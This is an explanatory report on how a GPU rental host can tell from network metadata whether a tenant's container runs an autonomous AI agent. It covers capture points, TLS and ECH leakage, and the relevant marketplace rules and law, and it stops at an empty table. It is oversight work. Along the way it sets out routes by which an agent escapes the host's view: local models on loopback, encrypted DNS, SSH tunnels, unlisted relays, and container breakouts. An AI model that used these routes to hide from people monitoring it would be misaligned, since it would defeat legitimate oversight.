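# What a GPU host can learn from the network traffic of an autonomous agent in a rented container

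## The rented container, the agent and what encryption leaves visible

People and small firms can rent their graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, to strangers through online GPU marketplaces. The renter's software runs on the owner's machine and uses the owner's internet connection. Encryption usually keeps the owner from reading what that software sends and receives, but the owner can still see which addresses it contacts, when, and how much data moves each way. Some renters now run autonomous agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. An owner may want to know whether such an agent is running on the machine, if only because its internet activity appears to come from the owner's address.

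### One rental

An owner with a four-GPU machine in a spare room might list it on Vast.ai, one of these marketplaces. According to Vast.ai's *General FAQ*, the owner installs the company's management software and sets a price. A customer finds the machine in the listings, rents it and runs commands on it, often over SSH, an encrypted protocol for controlling a remote computer. If the customer rents one of the four GPUs, then under the rules in Vast.ai's *Docker environment* they get exclusive use of it during the rental, a quarter of the machine's CPU capacity, and full internet access for their software. Other customers may be using the remaining GPUs at the same time.

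The *host* is the person or firm that owns the machine and rents out its GPUs. Hosts range from individuals with a single gaming PC to certified data centres. The *tenant* is the customer who rents the GPU and decides what runs on it. A tenant need not be a person. Vast.ai sells a service that rents and releases GPUs automatically as demand for a customer's application rises and falls, so a program may well have picked the host's machine for routine reasons.

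The tenant nearly always gets a *container*, an isolated set of processes that shares the kernel of the host's operating system, the core program that controls the hardware. According to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*, this sharing distinguishes a container from a virtual machine, which has its own complete operating system. Vast.ai uses Docker to run its containers. The marketplace's *Security FAQ* states that each container has its own files, processes and network, and that tenants cannot access each other's data.

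Container isolation does much less to protect a tenant from the host. In an older *FAQ*, Vast.ai concedes that few practical methods can guarantee the privacy of data on someone else's machine. A host with administrator rights could often list a container's processes or open its files. But the host can study network traffic without looking inside the container, because it already carries that traffic.

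### How packets leave the machine

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet carries a source address, a destination address and port numbers, which the receiving computer uses to pass the packet to the right program. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, software in a container has a network interface with an address, a gateway, a routing table and access to DNS, which turns names into addresses. By default the container uses the same DNS servers as the host, but the tenant's software can choose others.

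The container has a private address, such as 172.17.0.2, that works only inside the machine. A design note on Docker networking in the Debian Linux source archive describes how packets leave the container. A packet passes through a virtual cable into docker0, a software switch on the host, and the host's kernel then routes it out through the physical network card. The kernel also replaces the private source address with the machine's own, which is called masquerading.

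Inside the machine, before masquerading replaces a packet's private address, that address shows which container sent the packet. Afterwards, packets from every tenant carry the host's public address, so the host can tell tenants apart by address only if it records packets before the replacement. If a tenant runs a port scan (a series of connection attempts that looks for open services) on a stranger's server, the server's logs will show only the host's public address.

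The container can also receive connections from outside. Vast.ai gives each container up to 64 numbered ports on the machine's public address. In an example from *Docker environment*, anyone who connects to port 33526 at the public address 65.130.162.74 reaches whatever program is listening on port 8081 inside the container.

### What TLS hides

Much of this traffic is encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind https web addresses. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys. The client's first message is normally unencrypted because no shared key exists yet. After the server replies, both sides compute the same keys and encrypt everything that follows, including the certificate the server uses to prove its identity.

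*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, is designed so that only the two endpoints can read what they send each other after the handshake, even if an attacker controls the entire network between them. A host who does not look inside the container is in roughly the same position as that attacker, able to control the network but not to read those messages.

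Rescorla also states that TLS does not hide the length of the data. Anyone who watches the length and timing of encrypted packets can draw conclusions from them, most easily when there are only a few possible messages to tell apart. Software at either end can add padding, which is filler that disguises the true length, but TLS does not require this. Rescorla warns that thorough defences of this kind cause delays and extra traffic.

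The client's opening message also normally contains the *server name* (Server Name Indication, or SNI), which is the name of the site the client wants. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls it perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted, and specifies an extension that encrypts it. An observer can then see which service provider the client is connecting to, but not which of the provider's sites. An unencrypted DNS lookup or the server's address can still reveal the name.

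Encryption leaves *metadata* visible: addresses, ports, times, packet sizes and directions. When the agent sends an encrypted request to a language model, the host might see 40 kilobytes go to a certain server at 14:03:10 and 2 kilobytes come back over the next eight seconds, but it can't read the question or the answer. With SSH, the host can also see that a session is open and how much data moves through it, but not the commands.

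### What makes a program an agent

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent takes actions itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an *agent* as software that reaches a language model (over the internet or on the same machine), runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a homemade script of a few dozen lines meet this definition, so a search based on a list of known products would miss some agents.

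*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with standing instructions in a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

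The *harness* is the program around the model that runs the loop and the tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a harness and Claude as the model it calls. The model only produces output, while the harness executes commands and opens connections. The two can run on different machines, and what the host can observe depends on where each one runs.

### Three layouts

*Harness in the container, model elsewhere.* The tenant installs a harness such as Codex in the container and points it at a *model API*, a remote service that runs a language model and answers requests over the internet. Every round of the loop then crosses the host's network as an encrypted request and an encrypted reply. Codex sends the conversation so far with each request, which gives the host plenty to measure. Tools add their own traffic when they use the network, for example to install a package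 or fetch a web page, but editing a file or running a local test adds none. A web search may not create a separate connection to the sites searched, because Codex can use a search tool that the API provider runs on its own servers. The host's network then carries only the call to the model API.

The rented GPU does not run the model here. It may be running a training job that the agent is managing, or it may be idle. The destination of the agent's requests can also vary. The address of the model API is a setting in Codex, and Canale and Soulis list resellers and relays that pass requests on to a model under their own names.

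*Harness and model both in the container.* The tenant downloads an open-weight model, which anyone with the trained parameters can run, and runs it on the rented GPU. The harness calls it at a loopback address such as 127.0.0.1, which in a container means the container itself. Those calls never reach the docker0 switch or the network card, so Canale and Soulis say this setup produces no external traffic. The host therefore can't see the exchanges that would have shown the agent's loop running. It can still see the model download, often many gigabytes unless the files came with the container's image, as well as the tenant's own connection and whatever the tools do online. An agent that only writes and tests code could generate no external traffic for hours.

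There is a partial exception if a tenant rents two containers on the same machine and runs the model in one and the harness in the other. If the marketplace's setup lets the containers connect directly, the calls between them never go over the internet, but they do pass through the host's kernel, where the host could record them.

A tenant can run only the model in the container and keep the harness, which runs the agent's loop and tools, on another computer. With the port numbers from the earlier example, the harness connects to port 33526 at the host's public address and reaches a model server listening on port 8081 in the container. All the model calls cross the host's network, inbound this time. Nothing forces the tenant to set up TLS on that server, and without it the host could read the prompts. The tenant can instead carry the calls inside an SSH connection, which the connection command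 in Vast.ai's older *FAQ* allows for, and then the host sees only one SSH session.

In this arrangement, the traffic from the agent's actions doesn't cross the host's network. If the agent scans a company's servers or moves money out of a wallet, it does so from the computer where the harness runs. The host may also have trouble telling whether the calls to the model come from an agent, because a website where people chat with the model would send requests to the same port.

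A single rental can mix these layouts, for instance by running a small model in the container for easy steps and calling a remote model for hard ones.

### Three questions about one container

A host who wonders about an agent is often asking at once whether a language model is choosing the actions, whether a person is in charge, and whether the activity is permitted. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Someone can run an illegal port scan by hand, without a model. A developer can watch an agent fix a failing test, which involves both a model and a person and breaks no rule. An agent that nobody has looked at for a month might be doing something harmless, such as arithmetic. The host has to test separately how far the traffic answers each question, because evidence on one is often no evidence on another.

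Calls to a known model API are relevant to whether a model is choosing the program's actions, since they suggest that something in the container uses a language model. But a program can use a model without letting it choose actions. For example, a program that sends ten thousand product reviews to a model for sorting makes many calls, but none of the model's outputs turns into an action. Canale and Soulis also argue that every agent has a *behavioural twin*, which is the same program communicating with a service that has no AI in it.

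It is harder to tell from network traffic whether a person is in charge. An *agentic workload* is a rented job in which an agent runs, with or without an attentive user. An *unsupervised agent* is one that no person is directing or able to answer for. A person supervising an agent doesn't necessarily type in an SSH session before each risky step. In recent versions of Claude Code, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The user can interrupt at any time but may not do so for hours. The user also doesn't need SSH, since Anthropic lists Slack and a remote-control feature among the ways to reach the agent. A missing SSH session is therefore weak evidence that nobody is there, and an open one may belong to a script.

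Permission depends on agreements and laws that never pass through the container. Vast.ai's older *FAQ* treats cryptocurrency mining as an ordinary low-priority job that hosts can run on their own idle hardware, but the same packets would be a breach on a machine whose owner or contract forbids mining. Similarly, a security firm may run a port scan on a client's servers with the client's written consent, and the host will see the scan but not the consent.

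## Recording a container's traffic: where, in what detail and with what permission

Suppose two tenants rent GPUs on the same machine. Tenant A's container has the private address 172.17.0.2 and tenant B's has 172.17.0.3. A server at 203.0.113.8 receives thousands of failed SSH logins from the host's public address, 198.51.100.7, and the server's owner complains. Whether the host can tell which tenant's software made the attempts depends on where it was recording traffic, if anywhere.

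### Where a host can record

The most exact place to record a container's traffic is the virtual cable that connects it to the machine. One end is the container's network interface, and the other is an interface on the machine with a name like veth3f2a1c. If the host runs a capture program such as tcpdump on the machine's end, it records every packet that container sends or receives through the cable, and none from other containers' cables. This works even if the container's software forges its source address, because the host identifies the container by its cable. But Docker generates the interface's name when the container starts, and the interface disappears when the container stops, so the host has to note which name belonged to which rental.

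A single recording at docker0 covers both tenants, and the host can separate A from B afterwards by their private addresses. Palo Alto Networks describes firewall rules that pick out container traffic by the name docker0 or by address range, and a capture program can use the same filters. Because Docker reuses addresses, 172.17.0.2 may belong to a different tenant tomorrow. The host therefore needs an accurate log of when each container started and stopped to match the recorded traffic to the right tenant.

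The kernel also keeps an address-translation table, which contains no packets but lists each connection's private address and port before masquerading and the public ones afterwards. The kernel needs both to deliver replies. An entry might show that a connection from 172.17.0.3, port 51514, to the complainant's server left as 198.51.100.7, port 51514. If the complaint gives the time and that source port, the host knows the connection was B's. Without the source port, the host can't tell which tenant was responsible if both were contacting that server at the time. The kernel drops entries soon after connections close, and by default Linux doesn't count bytes in this table. To get flow records from it, a host has to turn counting on and save the entries as the kernel adds and removes them.

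If the host runs the DNS resolver that the containers use, its log records the time of each lookup, the name, the answer and the address the request came from. The host can tell tenants apart by their private addresses if the resolver runs on the rented machine, but on a home router all the lookups appear to come from the same machine. A tenant can avoid the log by using another resolver over an encrypted connection, and software that already has an IP address doesn't need a lookup. In the example the log might well be empty, since password-guessing programs often work through lists of IP addresses.

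The router is usually the last device under the host's control. It can record flows or packets for everything that leaves the building. It can distinguish the rented machine from the family laptop, but masquerading prevents it from distinguishing container A from container B. Home routers also commonly translate addresses a second time, in which case the host needs the translation tables from both the router and the machine to trace the complaint.

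A provider can, however, lease a tenant a dedicated address that only that tenant's own services may share, according to SoCal Linux Expo slides on the Akash marketplace (2026). The provider can then attribute connections from outsiders to that address to one tenant, even at the router.

A big advantage of recording at the router is that a tenant who takes over the machine can't easily tamper with the result. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of GPU clouds between April and July 2026. At multiple providers, the test program broke out of its container and gained administrator rights on the virtual machine underneath. One of the flaws the tests checked for, in NVIDIA's container software, had been public since 2025. An intruder with those rights on a host's machine could delete or falsify whatever the host had recorded there. In data centres,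 the network card may offer another recording point outside the machine's operating system. The paper describes NVIDIA's BlueField cards as separate computers, with their own processors and Linux installation, that often handle routing and firewall rules.

### Traffic that never reaches the bridge

All of these points miss the traffic between a harness and a model running in the same container. Each container has its own network namespace, a set of interfaces, addresses and routes within the shared kernel that includes a loopback interface. When the harness sends a request to 127.0.0.1, the kernel routes it through that loopback interface to the receiving program in the same namespace, so the packet never enters the virtual cable.

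However, the namespace is only a partition in a kernel that the host controls. With root access, the host can use the standard Linux command nsenter to run a program from its own filesystem inside the container's network namespace. It can run tcpdump this way to record traffic on the container's loopback interface without installing anything in the container.

The host could probably read captured traffic between the harness and a model server, because common servers such as vLLM and Ollama use unencrypted HTTP by default. The capture would contain the prompts, the model's replies and any tool calls it requested, which would nearly settle whether a model was choosing the actions. It would miss these exchanges if the harness loaded the model in its own process or reached it through a Unix socket, which connects programs without using the network.

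Lium, another GPU marketplace, says in its *Pod Security* documentation that a host on an ordinary machine can read a container's files and memory and observe plaintext traffic inside it. Lium also forbids hosts from doing any of this. Entering a container's namespace to read prompts is much closer to opening the tenant's files than to keeping a connection log at the router, even though the host might use tcpdump for both.

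### What virtual machines and confidential computing change

If the tenant's software runs in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, the host can't use nsenter to reach the namespaces inside. An administrator can still read an ordinary virtual machine's memory from outside, which confidential computing is meant to prevent. Lium's confidential machines use Intel TDX, a processor feature that protects the virtual machine with encryption. The host can run the virtual machine but can't read its memory or files. The tenant can also obtain attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware that the container is running inside such a machine.

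The host can still see the metadata because the packets leave over its network. It can also still read any data the software sends unencrypted. Red Hat says in a post on confidential containers that network communications need their own end-to-end encryption.

A virtual machine can make it harder to tell tenants apart. Several tenants' containers may share one of Lium's confidential virtual machines. If address translation happens inside it, every packet leaves with the virtual machine's address, and the host can't see the containers' private addresses. But if each tenant has a separate virtual machine, the host can record at that machine's virtual interface, which separates tenants as well as a container's cable does. Kata Containers can provide this separation by running containers inside small virtual machines. Superuser recommends it for AI workloads as protection against noisy or malicious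 neighbours.

### Flow records or every packet

A *flow record* summarises a connection in one line that gives its endpoints, ports, start time, duration and the bytes sent each way. A *packet capture* takes far more storage because it keeps every packet with its size and time, whether or not anyone can read the contents.

A 1 Gbit/s line can carry 125 megabytes a second, or 10.8 terabytes a day, in each direction. Few rentals keep a line full all day, so we assume that combined traffic in both directions averages 10% of one direction's capacity, or 12.5 megabytes a second. We also assume an average packet of 1,000 bytes, a 16-byte label added to each packet in the capture file, 50 new connections a second from the containers, and 100 bytes per flow record.

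| What the host keeps | Calculation | One day's storage |
|---|---|---|
| Every packet in full | 1.08 billion packets × 1,016 bytes | 1.1 TB |
| First 96 bytes of each packet | 1.08 billion packets × 112 bytes | 121 GB |
| Flow records only | 4.32 million connections × 100 bytes | 432 MB |

A 4-terabyte drive would hold less than four days of full packets, about a month of shortened ones, or roughly 25 years of flow records. If one tenant used the line's full capacity in one direction, full packets would fill the drive in under nine hours.

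The connection count is the least certain assumption. A training job that downloads one large dataset might open only a few hundred connections a day. A port scan that makes 1,000 attempts a second would add 86.4 million flow records a day, or 8.6 gigabytes. Flow records save hardly any space in that case, because an unanswered attempt may consist of one packet smaller than its record.

Flow records don't show what happens within a connection. Software often keeps a connection open and reuses it, so an agent might make 90 calls to a model API over two hours on a single connection. A single flow record of that connection would give one start time, one duration and two totals. A packet capture could show 90 outgoing bursts, each followed by a reply, and the pauses between them. Flow software usually splits a long connection into several records, for example one every few minutes, but these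 are still too coarse to separate individual calls.

| What the host wants to know | What flow records provide | What packets add |
|---|---|---|
| Which services the container contacts | Addresses and ports | The server name, if unencrypted, from the start of each connection |
| Whether it calls a model API | Destinations, times and totals | Separate requests and replies |
| Whether it handles wallets or mines | Destinations, ports and connection lengths | Sizes and rhythm of messages |
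| Whether it is scanning | Number of targets and unanswered attempts, usually enough | How the software builds its probes |
| Whether it uses a tunnel | Long connections to one endpoint | Clues to the kind of traffic inside |
| Whether it is copying itself elsewhere | Destination and bytes sent, enough to notice a large transfer | Separate steps within one connection |

For most of the right-hand column, the host needs only the size, direction and time of each packet. Keeping the first 96 bytes of each packet provides these, but it also records some of the contents. The Ethernet, IP and TCP headers are usually 54 to 66 bytes, so the other 30 or more bytes are data the software sent, which is readable if the connection is unencrypted. Those bytes are also too few to capture the server name reliably. A host who wants only metadata should have the capture program write out sizes, directions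 and times and discard the packets, with a separate log of server names if needed.

### What the marketplaces allow

A host who can record all this may still have agreed not to. One of the bluntest rules is in Lium's *Rental Workload Privacy* (2026), which prohibits hosts from accessing, inspecting or copying data from rental containers or their storage volumes. Since August 19, 2026, a confirmed breach has led to a permanent ban. A banned host gets no new rentals, though running ones continue. The rule covers containers and volumes, so it arguably doesn't cover a connection log on the router. Lium also asks hosts to contact its team before any operation that touches a rental.

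Runpod, a GPU cloud that has used both data centres and individual hosts, has chosen broader wording. Its FAQ has told customers that its terms prohibit hosts from trying to inspect their data or "usage patterns in any way". Read literally, this also covers flow records, because they reveal usage patterns.

TensorDock's rules are harder to reconcile. Its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) bars a host from accessing customer data, or any service a customer is using, without TensorDock's prior written consent. The *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024), which binds hosts as well as customers, prohibits "intercepting or monitoring a System's data or traffic without permission", and its definition of a system includes any network. Yet the hosting agreement also allows for a host's security measures cutting off customers after identifying malicious traffic, and waives the usual penalty of five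 hours' earnings if the disconnection is short. TensorDock evidently expects some hosts to run a firewall or an intrusion detector, which has to examine traffic to work. A host also needs documented evidence of illegal activity before it can ask to end the contract, and that evidence is difficult to gather without monitoring the customer's activity. A TensorDock host would be wise to get written permission for a specific kind of log before there is a complaint.

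Vast.ai requires hosts to isolate customers' data and protect it under its data-protection policy. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* adds that data-centre hosts sign a separate data-processing agreement, and describes Vast.ai's other verified hosts as manually tested for reliability. Neither that page nor the *Security FAQ* has a rule on whether a host may log connections. Salad, which runs customers' containers on home gaming PCs, says it takes technical measures to keep container contents inaccessible to the PC's owner. Salad also explains that the container's outbound traffic uses the owner's residential address, so these measures can't keep metadata from the owner's router.

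Marketplaces mostly supply tools for keeping machines rented and running. Akash Network gives providers commands for finding a deployment and closing its bid, and logs of the provider software. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposes letting Akash providers block applications that violate their policies, partly by checking a community database of known offenders. The plan would screen applications rather than analyse their traffic. It was still a draft when last updated in July 2025, with completion estimated for the end of 2026. Requirements that Runpod published for its data-centre partners include protection against denial-of-service attacks and reports on network performance, but no duty to record what tenants connect to.

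Some platforms monitor customers' activity themselves. GPUhub tells customers it will actively monitor the content their custom services expose and may report suspected crimes to the police. But Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* says the company does not actively monitor workloads on its Secure Cloud.

### Interception and data-protection law

US federal law treats contents and metadata separately. The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept the contents of electronic communications, but an exception lets providers of a communication service do so in the normal course of work when this is necessary to deliver the service or protect their rights or property. Courts have generally wanted a real connection between the monitoring and the threat. A host who gives tenants internet access could plausibly claim to be a provider. The exception would then support a short capture during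 an attack launched from the machine much better than continuous recording of every prompt on the loopback interface.

The Pen Register Act covers addressing and routing information, which is most of what a flow record contains. It generally requires a court order to record this information, but again exempts providers, this time for a wider range of purposes, including operating and testing the service and protecting its users from abuse. Connection logs kept to handle abuse complaints fit this exemption fairly well. A full packet capture is riskier, even if everything in it is encrypted, because the host is still storing contents, and it is less clear how the law treats contents that the host can't read.

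Consent is the other main exception. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is normally enough, but some states, including California, can require everyone's. A host would struggle to argue that a tenant consented by accepting the marketplace's terms when the marketplace promises in those terms that hosts won't inspect anything. TensorDock reserves for itself a right to intercept traffic when someone breaks its rules, but doesn't mention hosts.

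The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers records that relate to an identifiable person, as IP addresses often do. The EU's highest court ruled in the Breyer case in 2016 that even a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator who has legal means of identifying the user. A host's flow records may include the tenant's home IP address, from an SSH session, and the addresses of visitors to a website that the tenant runs. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity is unlikely to apply to someone who rents out a machine for money.

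The GDPR still allows security logging. It permits processing for a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh, and its preamble lists network security as such an interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The host must also tell people about the logging, collect no more than the purpose needs and delete the records when they are no longer necessary. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, but keeping flow records for 30 days, with a written reason, would be much easier to defend than keeping packets permanently. Separate EU rules on the confidentiality of communications can protect traffic data as well as contents on public networks, and national versions of those rules differ on when a business may keep traffic data.

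The host may be handling data inside the container on someone else's behalf. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* commits the company to process customers' personal data only on their documented instructions, and to bind any subprocessor by a written contract that protects the data at least as well. A host whose machine stores that data seems to fit the agreement's definition of a subprocessor. If the host copies prompts containing that data out of the container for its own purposes, it becomes a controller under the GDPR, the party that must justify the processing.

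### What hosts are known to do

There is little public evidence about what small hosts record, and the better evidence comes from larger firms. At one GPU cloud that Nanos and colleagues tested, a misconfigured monitoring system let them see measurements for every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The system held GPU use, project names, firewall and switch metrics, and, for some model servers, the number of requests and the delay before the first token of a reply. The operator could have seen a good deal of a tenant's model use without capturing any packets. This is what one professional operator collected while running its cloud, and we can't assume that somebody with two gaming PCs collects the same.

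Vast.ai, which has an interest in reassuring customers, argues in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have limited incentive to access customers' data, since a good standing takes time to build and finding a valuable dataset takes effort. That argument is about data theft. Hosts have a much clearer motive to watch for abuse, because the complaints arrive at the host's address.

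Even a host with a motive to keep logs may not have any. Docker on Linux keeps no history of connections unless someone sets it up, and many home routers keep little or none. If a small host uses default settings and reads the SSH complaint the next morning, the kernel will probably have already dropped the entries that could have been used to distinguish A from B.

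## Naming the services a container talks to

A host's flow records might show that tenant B's container, 172.17.0.3, connected to 192.0.2.20 on port 443 and received 3 gigabytes. The port suggests HTTPS, but the host can't tell from the address alone whether the data was Python packages, a film or a language model. To find out whose server it was, the host can look at the DNS lookup before the connection, the server name the client sends as it connects, and public records of who holds the address. The way the client's software builds its opening message is a weaker clue.

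### DNS lookups

Suppose B's container looks up files.pythonhosted.org, the resolver returns 192.0.2.20, and a moment later the container connects to that address. If the host runs the resolver, or records unencrypted queries on the container's virtual cable, it can match the connection to the name. For each connection, it searches for the latest answer to that container that included the same address.

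A DNS lookup proves that software in the container asked for a name's address. The host can only infer that the connection that followed was for the same name, and this inference is weaker when several names share an address. Shared addresses are common on a content-delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that serves many customers' sites. If the container looked up a weather site and a model API within the same minute and got the same address for both, the host can't tell from DNS which one the container then connected to.

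DNS answers also expire, and the detector that Canale and Soulis built read names from the Windows DNS cache, which drops expired answers. In one experiment, simulated agents each held one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, and the detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Over three repetitions, all twelve connections stayed open to the end, but the detector couldn't name any of them after 295 seconds. OpenAI's answers last at most 60 seconds, and in one repetition the detector never named the OpenAI connection. A host with a timestamped resolver log mostly avoids this, because the log keeps answers after they expire. The host only has to search the log back to shortly before the connection opened.

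Encrypted DNS is a more serious limit, since it leaves the host with the outside resolver's address but none of the names.

### The server name

The server name in the client's opening message is usually better evidence than DNS because it is part of the connection itself. It also largely solves the CDN problem, since connections to the same shared address can carry different names. Network monitors such as Zeek log this name automatically. The monitor needs the whole opening message, which can now fill more than one packet because keys designed to resist quantum computers are much larger.

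The server name (SNI) field in the TLS handshake shows the host which name the client asked for. The client fills in this field, so it doesn't prove that the server belongs to the named site. The server's certificate is better evidence, because a certificate authority has checked that its holder controls the names in it. Under TLS 1.2, the host can read the certificate as it passes. TLS 1.3 encrypts it, so the host has to check indirectly, by looking up the name or by connecting to the same address and asking for the same name. If the server presents a valid certificate for that name, the name is very probably right. A lookup that returns a different address proves little, because CDNs give out different addresses at different times and places.

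A server name can correctly identify a service without showing what the container is using it for. Canale and Soulis mark eight of the 184 model endpoints in their catalogue as shared with non-AI traffic, including huggingface.co, where people download models but also read web pages and fetch datasets. Azure OpenAI, however, through which Microsoft resells OpenAI models, gives each customer a separate subdomain, so the server name can identify the customer's account as well as the service.

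### Encrypted Client Hello in 2026

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the extension that hides the server name, uses a public key that the site's provider publishes, normally in DNS. The client encrypts its real opening message with this key and puts it inside an outer message whose server name doesn't identify the site. The provider decrypts the inner message and connects the client to the right site. For sites on Cloudflare, the largest CDN to offer ECH, the host sees only the outer name, cloudflare-ech.com.

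Rescorla and colleagues published the ECH standard in March 2026, after deployment had begun. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found 1.1 million with ECH in February 2025, 99.99% of them at Cloudflare. Cloudflare turns ECH on by default for its free customers, so a model provider on a paid Cloudflare plan may not have it. In Firefox data from April to September 2025, about one client in five used ECH on a given day, but only about 180 million of more than 60 billion connections used it.

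Those figures come from browsers and websites, and a rented container mostly runs neither. Much of its software is written in Python, which normally relies on the OpenSSL library for TLS. OpenSSL (2026) announced ECH support in March and released it in version 4.0 in April. Upgrading the library is not enough, because an application still has to obtain the key and enable ECH. A reader commenting on Caswell's (2026) release announcement also noted that support for 4.0 ends in May 2027, while support for the older 3.5 lasts until April 2030, which gives cautious system builders a reason to wait. In *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić (2026) expected the new version to take some years to spread through operating systems. Python programs in rented containers therefore probably still send the server name unencrypted. Programs written in Go or Rust may change sooner, because Hajda and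 colleagues list ECH support in the main TLS libraries for both.

Clients without a key often send a dummy ECH field of random bytes, so that network equipment can't block ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic. An ECH field therefore doesn't prove that the real name is hidden. If the visible name belongs to an ordinary site, the field is most likely a dummy. Hajda and colleagues found some odd exceptions, with google.com as the visible name for eight ECH configurations on Amazon servers in Tokyo and three on servers of the hosting firm Hetzner in Helsinki. A host could notice the mismatch by checking who holds the server's address.

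*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) stresses that even with ECH, an unencrypted DNS lookup or an address that serves only one site can reveal the name. Uneven configuration is another leak. Among 150,778 domains that offered ECH, Hajda and colleagues found 5,207 where ECH worked on the main name but consistently failed on subdomains such as www, cdn or api. This matters for agents because programs tend to call services at api subdomains.

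Companies that need to monitor their own networks can remove the ECH keys from DNS answers, as Ristić describes. A host could do the same to its tenants, but that would mean altering their traffic as well as recording it, which is much harder to reconcile with the marketplaces' rules.

### Who holds the address

When the host has no name for a service, it still has the IP address. Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, and routing data shows which network carries it. Often this identifies only the hosting company. An address held by Amazon could belong to an Amazon service or to any customer renting a server there. Amazon's published list of ranges separates some of its own services, such as its CDN, from rented servers, but it doesn't name the customers.

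An address is much better evidence when it falls in a range that the provider reserves for one service. Anthropic documents such ranges for its API. Canale and Soulis found that a connection to the IPv4 range was enough to identify the service, even after the name had expired from the cache. The other four providers they tested, OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, were behind shared CDNs, so their addresses identified only the CDN. A host may therefore be able to recognise a connection to Claude from the address alone, but not a similar connection to GPT.

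Lists of ranges also go out of date. An earlier version of the Canale and Soulis catalogue lacked Anthropic's IPv6 range, so a host using it would have missed any calls to Anthropic over IPv6. Last year's list can also produce a false match if the provider has since given up the addresses.

### Handshake fingerprints

JA4 turns the client's opening message into a short code. A code that begins t13d1516h2 means TLS 1.3 over TCP with a server name present, 15 encryption options, 16 extensions and a preference for HTTP/2. Two hashes follow, one computed from the encryption options and the other mainly from the extensions. The older JA3 method hashes the lists in the order the client sends them, so its code keeps changing for software that shuffles the order, a problem JA4 avoids by sorting the lists first.

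The code describes the client's TLS library, as Canale and Soulis note, and reveals little about the destination. The host can use it to notice that two different kinds of software in a container are contacting the same site, or that a program that identifies itself as Chrome in an unencrypted request elsewhere doesn't open its connections the way Chrome does. The host can't use the code to pick out an agent, because a Python agent and a Python script that downloads weather data may use the same library with the same settings and so have identical codes. A routine library update can also give a program a different code when its behaviour hasn't changed.

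### Resellers and relays

Even when the host is certain of a service's name, that service may be a middleman. An *aggregator* such as OpenRouter resells hundreds of models from many companies through one API. If the host sees openrouter.ai, it knows that the container uses a language-model service, but not whether Anthropic, Google or a small firm with open-weight models handled the request. Hosted gateways such as Portkey or Cloudflare's AI Gateway cause similar uncertainty because they pass requests to a provider the customer has chosen, usually adding logging or spending limits.

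A *relay* offers a provider's API under its own domain, which may be known only to its customers. Canale and Soulis tested an agent that used one, and their detector missed it because the domain was not in the catalogue and nothing else identified the service as a language model. The host could likewise read the relay's name without knowing that there was a model behind it.

If the records contain no known model API, this is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the container uses a model. A model could also be running on the rented GPU itself.

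### What an ordinary rental contacts

An unfamiliar name is informative only if the host knows what familiar ones look like. The table below is based on how common tools work rather than on measured rentals, so it doesn't show how often containers contact each destination.

| Stage | Usual destinations | Usual traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Image registries (Docker Hub, NVIDIA's nvcr.io), package indexes (PyPI, conda, npm, Ubuntu's archive), GitHub, Hugging Face | Large downloads, mostly near the start |
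| Training | Hugging Face or object storage such as Amazon S3, experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases | Datasets in, a trickle of measurements out, large saved models out |
| Inference | Hugging Face or object storage for the model, then the tenant's users or a job queue | One large download, then many small exchanges |
| Rendering | Object storage or the tenant's file server, sometimes a licence server | Scenes and textures in, finished frames out |
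| Any stage | SSH or a Jupyter notebook, DNS, time servers | Long sessions and small lookups |

The image registry may not appear in the container's traffic. Docker normally downloads the image through a program on the machine itself before the container exists, so the download crosses the physical network card but not the container's virtual network interface. A host that records only at the virtual interface will miss the download, and the container will seem to start with its software already installed.

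Several of these destinations are normal for a rented GPU, though they would look suspicious in an office. A security team might ask why an accountant's laptop is downloading 15 gigabytes from Hugging Face, but people who rent GPUs often make such downloads. Even calls to a commercial model API have routine explanations, because people use large models to write training examples for small ones or to grade the small models' answers.

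The closest thing to a controlled baseline in Canale and Soulis is five developer tasks on a Windows laptop: installing an npm package, cloning a Git repository, downloading a large Python package, building a .NET project, and building a Go project. They emptied the caches first so that each task used the network. Their detector, which looks for the names and addresses of model services, flagged none of the five. But an agent setting up a training job will also contact PyPI and GitHub, so a list full of routine destinations isn't evidence against an agent being present.

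A host with many past rentals can build a better baseline from its own records, if the marketplace's rules allow it to keep them. It needs only the names, the number of rentals each appeared in, and rough byte totals. A name that appeared in 80 of 100 rentals hardly distinguishes one tenant from another. A name that has never appeared is worth checking, though it will usually be a tenant's own server.

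### Ten flows from one rental

In this invented example, B's rental begins at 14:00. The host records traffic on the container's cable, logs server names and runs the default resolver. By 17:00 it has recorded the following flows, where "in" means traffic to the container and "out" means traffic from it.

| Start | Flow | Evidence | Service | Still unknown |
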